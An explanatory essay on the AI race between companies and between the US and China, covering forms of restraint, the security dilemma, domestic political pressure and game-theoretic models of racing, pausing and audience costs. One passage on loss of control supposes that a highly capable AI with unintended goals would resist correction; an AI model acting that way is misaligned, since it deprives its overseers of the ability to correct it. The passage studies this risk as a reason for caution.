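# Restraint in the AI race when the public wants confrontation

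## What an AI race is and what restraint in it means

An AI race is a competition among states or companies to be first or strongest in artificial intelligence, in which each speeds up because the others might. Restraint means choosing to do less than one could, for instance by building more slowly or withholding a finished system. The alternative, confrontation, means trying to outpace, weaken or punish a rival through measures such as crash programmes, export controls or threats. A leader choosing between them must consider both the rival and the public at home, which may reward toughness and punish anything that looks like weakness.

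Most talk of winning the AI race is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence would far outperform them. Some strategists believe that whoever builds such a system first would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that they could impose their will on all rivals and keep doing so.

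### Two races

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races. One is among about five companies (perhaps only two, and at most a dozen), including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other is between the United States and China.

The race between companies is easier to observe. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that outside testing of new models had shrunk to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. He grants that practice has made testing quicker, but thinks competition accounts for part of the change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each written into their safety policies that they might relax their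 safeguards if others did.

It is less clear whether China is racing to build AGI. The White House called its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Beijing's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Several heads of Chinese AI companies do want to build AGI, though with a fraction of the money American companies have. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public", which is a large qualification. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blunter view, that the actual AGI race is among mostly American companies.

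People in each race use the other to justify their own speed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, according to Transformer. Politicians make similar arguments. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 for beating China through innovation and against "European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats his argument as typical of how race talk narrows what regulators attempt. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on voluntary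 reviews of new models because he did not want to hinder America's lead over China. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

Companies competing with each other can also encourage the race between countries. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, urged US policymakers on 14 May 2026 to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the rivalry with China as an asset for American AI firms because it wins them government support.

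### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, made the best-known case against the term "AI arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that nobody can count it the way they count missiles. He then applied a test proposed by the political scientist Michael Wallace in 1979, which defines an arms race as two or more rivals of comparable strength increasing their military spending at abnormal rates, at the same time and because of each other. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent and can reach 25. American military spending on AI was about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

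That figure is out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for a single office working on autonomous weapons, which had $225.9 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The whole request was 42 percent larger than the current budget. DefenseScoop reports a smaller but still fourfold rise, from the $13.4 billion that officials had sought for autonomous systems a year earlier to $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and logistics. Growth this large meets Wallace's threshold for the United States, but it does not meet his full definition. A request is not yet spending, drones are only partly AI, and the definition also requires China to be surging and each side to be reacting to the other.

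Other critics object to the word "race". Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, asked what anyone was racing toward. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that there is no finish line and that leads do not last, because knowledge spreads. When OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, competitors learned that the method worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit exceptions, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades. A system able to improve itself might be another, though they doubt that the gains would compound fast enough to preserve a lead.

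"Race" seems a fair word for competitors who speed up out of fear of one another, whether or not there is a finish line. "Arms race" fits only part of what they are doing, but the label matters. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that arms races do not reliably cause war, but those within an existing rivalry are associated with a markedly higher probability of it, and the United States and China are already rivals.

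### Four forms of restraint

The simplest form of restraint is slowing development. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. Advocates call this approach pacing, which means managing the speed of development, without halting it, so that safeguards keep up.

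A developer can also finish a system and withhold it from the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model capable of finding thousands of weaknesses in supposedly secure networks, and gave access only to more than 50 large organisations. Ferguson regards this as a show of strength to Anthropic's competitors, presented as precaution. A withheld model may also still be used. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations.

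Leaving an advantage unused is harder to recognise. The US government can deny Chinese companies advanced AI chips, but it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. But David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argued for chip sales on competitive grounds, saying it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into making its own. Loosening the controls looks like restraint whichever motive is behind it, so identifying the motive requires other evidence.

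The last form of restraint is leaving a provocation unanswered. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy its models' abilities. The technique, called distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic wanted a crackdown, but the US and Chinese governments agreed at their September 2026 summit to open talks on AI risks, as Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* recounts. The example is imperfect because a government can talk to a rival and retaliate against it in the same month.

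### The security dilemma and the domestic audience

States can end up racing even when none of them wants to. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the mechanism, the security dilemma, in 1978. One state takes a step for its own safety. Its rival cannot tell whether the step is defensive, so it assumes the worst and arms in response, which the first state then takes as proof that it was right to worry. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Brundage, argues that AI makes this worse because outsiders cannot easily inspect the datasets, private code and computing clusters where progress is made. Arbel and Tokson argue that describing AI development as a race can itself create the dilemma. Still, Scharre cites Charles Glaser's view that competing is sometimes the rational policy even when the rival will arm in return.

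Every country has hawks, who tend to favour toughness towards a rival, and doves, who tend to favour accommodation, but the security dilemma treats each state as a single actor. A person's view of the rival also does not determine their view of the technology. Amodei, for example, wants strict chip controls against China, but on 12 September 2026 he also called on the leading AI companies to slow down, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026).

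A leader's domestic audience is the people at home who can reward or punish that leader. In a democracy, it includes voters, legislators, rivals in and outside the leader's party, the media, industry and officials. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year on the argument that AI rules would help China. But some of the pressure goes the other way. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, helped defeat a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and polls find that people want both to stay ahead of China and to slow down.

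In a one-party state such as China, citizens cannot vote the leadership out, so the most important audience is inside the system: senior party figures, the military and security services, economic ministries, large firms and the scientists who advise the government. State media and nationalist opinion also matter, though the party shapes much of both. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, responded to the American calls for a slowdown by saying development comes first. Reporters at Global Times, a state-run newspaper, attributed those calls to a wish to keep control of the market.

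Hawks in one country can weaken doves in the other. At a Shanghai conference in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the US Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

### The dangers of racing and of falling behind

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. At most one side can win, and the simplest danger is that a rival overtakes the side that started the race.

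They also worry that a race could lead to war. It speeds up the automation of weapons and leaves less time for decisions in a crisis. Since nobody can measure AI power well, both sides may expect to win a fight. A state that fears a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may also attack while it still can. They doubt that either country would readily attack a nuclear-armed opponent over research that looks harmless, but an evident "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, might change that. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks nuclear deterrence would survive, because decoys, concealment and alternative delivery systems would defeat even a very capable attacker, who could never rehearse the strike. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could be enough to prompt an attack.

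Unlike earlier arms races, an AI race carries the danger of losing control of the technology itself. Developers do not know how to ensure that a highly capable system pursues the goals they intend, and a system with other goals would have reason to resist correction. Racing leaves less time to solve this problem, draws people and money away from safety research, and encourages secrecy. The least cautious developer may then decide the outcome for everyone. This danger matters to the whole case for restraint because a country can win the race and still lose control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that the stakes justify precaution even for someone who thinks catastrophe is improbable.

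Many in Washington think falling behind is the greater danger. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose goals do not quite match human ones. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Amodei, who has called for slowing down, also thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds that claim more asserted than demonstrated and asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination.

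The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most careful case in 2024 that a country has to race first to be able to hold back later. He argued that a country with a healthy lead can be cautious because it can use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan works only if China neither attacks beforehand nor refuses American terms afterwards, and if Washington actually uses its lead for safety. Kreps favors speed for a different reason, because she thinks the long, murky period before AGI is the most dangerous one. A quick and visible arrival would then be safer, though rivals in a race have strong incentives to hide their progress.

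This disagreement is partly about facts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Slower American releases would give them less to copy. Limits on American computing power would remove a sizable part of the lead, though probably not all of it. If those estimates are roughly right, the fear of falling behind is a strong objection to a long halt but a much weaker one to a delay of a few weeks.

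### The question in testable form

When a leader thinks restraint is wiser but the domestic audience wants toughness, that pressure could make restraint impossible, politically damaging or merely awkward. If restraint is impossible, leaders will never try it, or will soon reverse themselves or lose office. If it is damaging, they will manage it but lose votes or have to make concessions to the hawks, such as a new weapons programme. If it is merely awkward, a good explanation or private talks with the rival will be enough, and little lasting harm will follow. Which of these happens could depend on whether the leader already has a reputation as a hawk, whether he or she has made public threats that are embarrassing to abandon, whether the rival also holds back and can prove it, and whether the audience notices the restraint. It also depends on whether the public wants confrontation or only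 its loudest members do.

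## Game theory of racing and holding back

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its simplest models of a race leave the public out and treat each country or company as a single actor that wants the best result for itself.

### Two games and the beliefs behind them

Suppose two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma in which each decides whether to race or hold back without knowing the other's decision. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because both have spent heavily and neither has gained on the other. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

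Suppose that if either side races, both also face a danger, such as losing control of a superintelligence, that lowers each side's expected payoff by 3.

| | No shared danger | Shared danger costing 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both race | 1 each | −2 each |
| One races alone | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, −3 for the other |

Racing alone now yields less than joint restraint, so a country that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. But a country that expects its rival to race will still race, because racing yields −2 and holding back yields −3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare. The two stable outcomes are that both countries hold back or both race, and which one occurs depends on trust. With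 these numbers, each side will hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If the loss from the danger were 5, 25 percent would be enough.

Which game fits the AI race depends on what one believes about the technology. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which rival governments care more about relative capability than absolute safety. Each cuts safety to the minimum because defeat by a rival is an immediate threat and misalignment a distant one. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence is powerful enough to race for must also think that the race could provoke a preventive war and that losing control of the system would be ruinous. In their illustrative payoffs, joint restraint is worth 10, racing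 alone 2, joint racing 1 and lone restraint 0. A state with those payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

That result comes mostly from the value of 10. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly arrives at a stag hunt by raising the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, after arguing that cooperation is feasible and need not make war more likely. A payoff table can show which beliefs make restraint stable, but not whether governments hold them. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a government that doesn't. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise, so it builds if it considers the two outcomes equally bad.

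*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) examines more fully how these beliefs affect the choice to race or pause, using a model in which one of two states is ahead and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both states think losing control would do little harm compared with losing the race, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If they think the harm would be greater, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does too. If they think it would be very great, each pauses whatever the other does. In some cases the leader pauses while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner's prize is smaller or when there is moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns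 for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the paper acknowledges that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a higher catastrophic risk widens the conditions under which rational actors deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it, so more danger does not always favour restraint. The payoff example suggests how this can happen. A country facing a racing rival gets a payoff 1 higher if it races too, however large the shared danger, because its own restraint does not remove that danger. Holding back is the best reply to a racing rival only if one country's restraint makes the world safer by itself, for instance because two hurried projects are much more dangerous than one.

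### Repeated rounds, hidden breaches and false alarms

AI developers compete again with each new generation of models, and this repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. With the first set of payoffs, suppose both countries hold back until one of them races, after which both race forever. Let *w* be the weight a country puts on the next round compared with this one.

Holding back forever yields 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). A breach yields 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good as a breach when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, so *w* must be at least 0.5. Even then, restraint is not guaranteed, because two countries that expect each other to race will keep racing at any value of *w*.

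The weight *w* reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round in which the rival can respond. A leader who believes the next system will bring a decisive strategic advantage has a *w* close to zero, so the threat of future racing won't deter that leader.

Hidden breaches raise the threshold. If the rival detects a breach with probability *q*, restraint requires a weight *w* of at least 1/(1 + *q*). That is 0.67 if the rival catches half of all breaches and 0.91 if it catches one in ten. Slow detection also raises the threshold. A side that can cheat for two rounds before the rival notices will hold back only if *w* is at least 0.71, or 0.84 if it can cheat for four.

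False alarms can end cooperation even when nobody cheats. Suppose that in each round there is a 10 percent chance that honest behaviour looks like a breach. The threshold rises only to 0.56, but cooperation collapses after ten rounds on average. The rivals could instead agree to race for two rounds after an apparent breach and then return to restraint. A false alarm would then interrupt cooperation for two rounds instead of ending it. But the punishment for cheating would also be milder, so even with perfect detection they would need a *w* of at least 0.62.

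### Racing to the Precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be rather than whether to race or hold back. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which leaves every team with nothing. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − *e* if a rival's does, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

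A team that gives up a little safety is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. When none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, so it rises with enmity and the number of teams. It falls as μ grows, because capability then matters more relative to skimping on safety.

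The effect of information is less obvious. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford to be careful. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, so a close race is the dangerous kind. With μ set at 1.5, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
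|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The risk is lowest when developers don't know their own abilities, though they could hardly choose not to know. The two more realistic cases differ little in risk here, and which is safer depends on the enmity between teams. Having two teams instead of five, or halving the enmity between two teams, affects the risk much more. Fewer teams are safer, except that when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team that gambles is less likely to beat a large field.

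### Luck, laggards and safer technology

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, and the warning about information depends partly on that assumption. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow luck to affect who wins. They call a race decisive when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety improves a team's chances more.

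Learning about a rival can then make the race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but cut back on safety when they discover a narrow one. In a highly decisive race, the harm from narrow gaps outweighs the benefit from wide ones, so secrecy is safer, as Armstrong and colleagues found for fierce rivals. In a less decisive race, openness is safer. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the switch comes at a level of decisiveness where a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning. They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. American physicists published openly on fission while a bomb seemed a distant prospect and began concealing results around 1940, when it seemed more achievable. This fits the model, but the outbreak of war in Europe would also explain the secrecy.

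Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model a race in which states can wait until they understand a technology better. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A capable and hostile laggard is more dangerous, because cutting corners gives it a real chance of winning. If safety research makes a powerful version of a technology somewhat safer, states that had been avoiding it may start to use it, and the overall risk may rise.

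A leader might therefore want to give a laggard a reason not to gamble. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards of leadership are high, whether it works depends on how far behind the laggard is.

### Slowing down while watching a rival

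Several models from 2026 let rivals adjust their speed as they go. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Each firm's profits grow with its own progress, at a rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a rate β.

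If the risk of disaster from racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable but permanent racing is not. Between these thresholds, either racing or pacing can last, as in a stag hunt. With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research at half speed, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a risk of 0.9, a leader that slows temporarily while its rival races earns 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it keeps racing, so it races even though both firms would prefer to pace. In this model, unlike in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, high danger rules out permanent racing because the danger depends on the leading firm's position, so a leader that slows down makes itself safer even if its rival does not slow down.

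Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Companies use models internally before they release them, so a firm can race in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if rivals can respond soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators track unreleased models.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models firms that can stop only once and for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, one can stop knowing that its rival will follow. Both may race until disaster if detection is too slow, or if each thinks it too likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. Faster detection can make matters worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Detection has to become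 faster still before stopping first is attractive again.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a race among three labs, using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the model assumes a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common limit on research lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 4.1 percent. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, lowers the risk only to 53.6 percent. A single lab that slows down achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partially. The comparison between policies is more informative than any of the percentages, though it too depends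 on how quickly safety research is assumed to produce results.

A pause between countries may also become harder to maintain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind, close to ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese developers. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But both sides keep adding computing power during the pause, so by the end of the second year a secret programme could close the same gap in 5.7 months. As the time to respond shrinks, the two countries need more monitoring. In the paper's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

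### Restraint without a treaty

Rivals can begin to hold back before they agree on anything. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a series of small conciliatory steps, carries them out on schedule and invites the other to respond in kind. Each step should be easy to check and should leave the country taking it secure and able to retaliate. If the rival reciprocates, the next steps can be larger. President Kennedy's suspension of atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 is the usual example.

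The payoff example shows why this can be a good bet. A country that stops racing for one round while its rival continues gets 0 instead of 1. If the rival then holds back for good, the country gains 2 in every later round. With a *w* of 0.8, those later gains are worth 8 today, so the step is worth taking if the chance of a lasting response is at least one in eight. With a *w* of 0.5, the chance must be at least one in two.

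A small step proves little, because a country that intends to cheat could also take it without losing much. A costly signal is an act that is convincing because a country with other intentions would lose too much by doing it. It is stronger evidence of the sender's intentions, but the sender also loses more if the rival does not respond.

*Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), by the political scientist George Downs and the statistician David Rocke, examines tacit bargaining, in which states try to influence a rival's arms policy through what they build or decline to build, without negotiating. Such actions are ambiguous. A competitor could have read Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, as either restraint or a change of schedule. A rival that misses a signal of restraint gives nothing in return, and one that mistakes routine work for a breach may retaliate against a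 partner that kept to the bargain. Both mistakes are more likely without an agreed definition of a breach.

### Why inspection is hard to accept

A treaty can define a breach and provide for inspectors, but inspectors may learn too much. Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that could arm in secret and a rival that wants to prevent it. Monitoring makes it easier for the rival to detect cheating, but it also makes the state weaker in a war, because an inspection that reveals a hidden weapon can also reveal targets.

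A deal that relies on such openness works only if monitoring is good enough that the risk of losing the deal's benefits outweighs the gain from cheating, but does not expose the monitored state so much that its rival would do better by attacking it than by keeping the deal. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the deal fails even though it would have left both states better off. Without a deal, the state in the model refuses monitoring to protect its position in a war, even though its rival already knows that it will arm. Keeping inspectors out is therefore not in itself a sign of cheating.

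This problem makes some of the other results look optimistic. Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring. If openness also made a country less secure, a pause would be harder to sustain than the model suggests.

How serious the problem is for AI depends on what an agreement covers. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control to fail for AI in general, because military and civilian systems are nearly indistinguishable and both sides will use them everywhere. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see and which a country could keep separate from the computers that run its military AI. They acknowledge that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

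## Models of leaders who answer to a hawkish public

Leaders decide whether their countries race or hold back, and they also want to stay in office. In the earlier payoff example, each country gets 3 a round from joint restraint, 1 from joint racing and 5 from racing alone. The threat of permanent racing after a breach can sustain restraint if *w*, the weight each side puts on the next round, is at least 0.5. Now suppose that the public is hawkish and a leader loses support worth *h* for every round of holding back.

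Joint restraint is then worth 3 − *h* a round to the leader, or (3 − *h*)/(1 − *w*) in total. A breach still yields 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), so restraint requires a *w* of at least (2 + *h*)/4. At *h* = 1 the threshold is 0.75. At *h* = 2 no *w* is high enough, because joint restraint is now worth no more to the leader than joint racing, so the threat of future racing does not deter a breach.

The same public that can undermine restraint can also support it, if the leader has publicly promised to hold back and people dislike broken promises. If racing first carries a one-off penalty of 1, a breach yields 4 in the first round instead of 5, and the threshold becomes (1 + *h*)/3. At *h* = 1, it falls from 0.75 to about 0.67.

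| Charge for each round of restraint (*h*) | Weight needed with no promise | Weight needed if breaking a promise costs 1 | Weight needed if it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |

At *h* = 2, the leader gains 4 by racing first, so only a penalty of 4 or more would help. A promise can keep a leader from racing under moderate public pressure, but it does little if the public finds restraint intolerable.

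The risk of losing office also lowers *w*. A leader who gives the next round a weight of 0.9, but has only an 80 percent chance of still being in office, has an effective weight of 0.72. That is enough to sustain restraint when the public is indifferent, but not when *h* is 1.

A shared danger doesn't remove the pressure either. In the earlier stag hunt, a leader would hold back only if they thought the rival was at least 50 percent likely to do the same. A charge of 0.5 raises that threshold to 75 percent, and a charge of 1 raises it to 100 percent.

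All this assumes that the public notices restraint, dislikes it even when the rival reciprocates, and also punishes a leader for abandoning it. The last two attitudes are somewhat at odds, and much of the argument over audience costs is about whether people hold both.

### Audience costs in a crisis

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for failing to follow through on a public threat or promise. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis between two states in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on.

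Suppose war is worth −4 to each leader and conceding at the start is worth 0, meaning that the leader loses only the disputed prize. Each public escalation lowers the value of backing down by 1 for the first leader but by only 0.5 for the second. After five escalations, backing down is worth −5 to the first leader, who would therefore rather fight. It is worth −2.5 to the second, who will back down on realising that the first will not.

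Escalation also gives each side evidence of the other's willingness to fight. A leader who is bluffing would rather back down early, when doing so causes less political damage at home, so a leader who keeps escalating is increasingly likely to be willing to fight. In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Publicly known military strength and interests have no direct effect on who backs down once the crisis has begun, because both leaders took them into account before entering it. Both leaders risk committing themselves before either learns how determined the other is.

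Public threats therefore make restraint harder for a leader who wants it. A president who threatens to punish China unless it stops a training run will have more trouble letting the matter drop than one who said nothing. Public promises of restraint might make restraint easier, as in the payoff example, but that extends the theory, which deals mainly with threats.

Fearon suggested that democracies generate larger audience costs than authoritarian states. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, points out that this was a working hypothesis about which leaders face such costs, and that the model itself does not involve elections. It could apply to a Chinese leader who fears other senior party figures, provided they can punish him and Washington knows they can. The model assumes that an audience will punish a leader for backing down, but does not explain why.

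### Do audiences punish empty threats?

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders seldom make the kind of threat the theory depends on. They warn of unspecified "grave consequences" so they can still back down, because they don't want to commit to war before they know how far the rival will go. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, found no threat that committed its maker to anything new.

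Snyder and Borghard also argue that people care more about the policy than about whether a leader's words and deeds match. The clearest evidence for audience costs would be a public that opposed force before a threat and then punished the leader for not using it, but they found no clear case of this. During the 1898 confrontation with France over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, the British government published its uncompromising diplomatic correspondence. Some scholars read this as a deliberate attempt to make backing down harder, but the public was already furious at France, and hard-liners in the cabinet were already pressing the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to stand firm.

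Snyder and Borghard accept that people care about national honour, but argue that they care about it whether or not their leader has made a threat. Foreign autocrats may not notice or understand the domestic pressures on a democratic leader. Survey experiments have found that people disapprove of empty threats, but Snyder and Borghard doubt that real news coverage makes a leader's inconsistency as obvious as a survey does.

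Marc Trachtenberg, a historian of the Cold War, reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after examining crises among the great powers. As Slantchev summarises it, Trachtenberg found that leaders avoid binding themselves, that opponents take little notice when they do, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. Slantchev sees a tension here, because leaders would have no reason to avoid commitments that didn't bind them. He also finds audience costs in Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling over Morocco, and the government suffered badly at home when it then accepted a settlement that looked humiliating. Germany was not a democracy, so the case is also evidence against the idea that only democratic leaders face audience costs.

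Historical cases may be a poor place to look for audience costs. If leaders avoid threats they would be punished for abandoning, the largest audience costs never appear in the record. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share the critics' doubts about the theory but think that tracing decisions through case studies tests it much less effectively than Trachtenberg believes. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that anyone can observe what happens to them afterwards. For instance, Britain's government backed down at Suez in 1956, and they find that the public did not punish it for the empty threat.

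The dispute matters for restraint because, if the critics are right, people judge a leader's policy rather than the leader's consistency. A hawkish public will then punish a leader for holding back, whether or not there was ever a threat, but will hardly punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint that it never liked. The threshold in the payoff example would stay at 0.75. A promise would bind only if other members of the domestic audience, such as legislators who had backed the agreement or officials who had negotiated it, punished the leader for breaking it.

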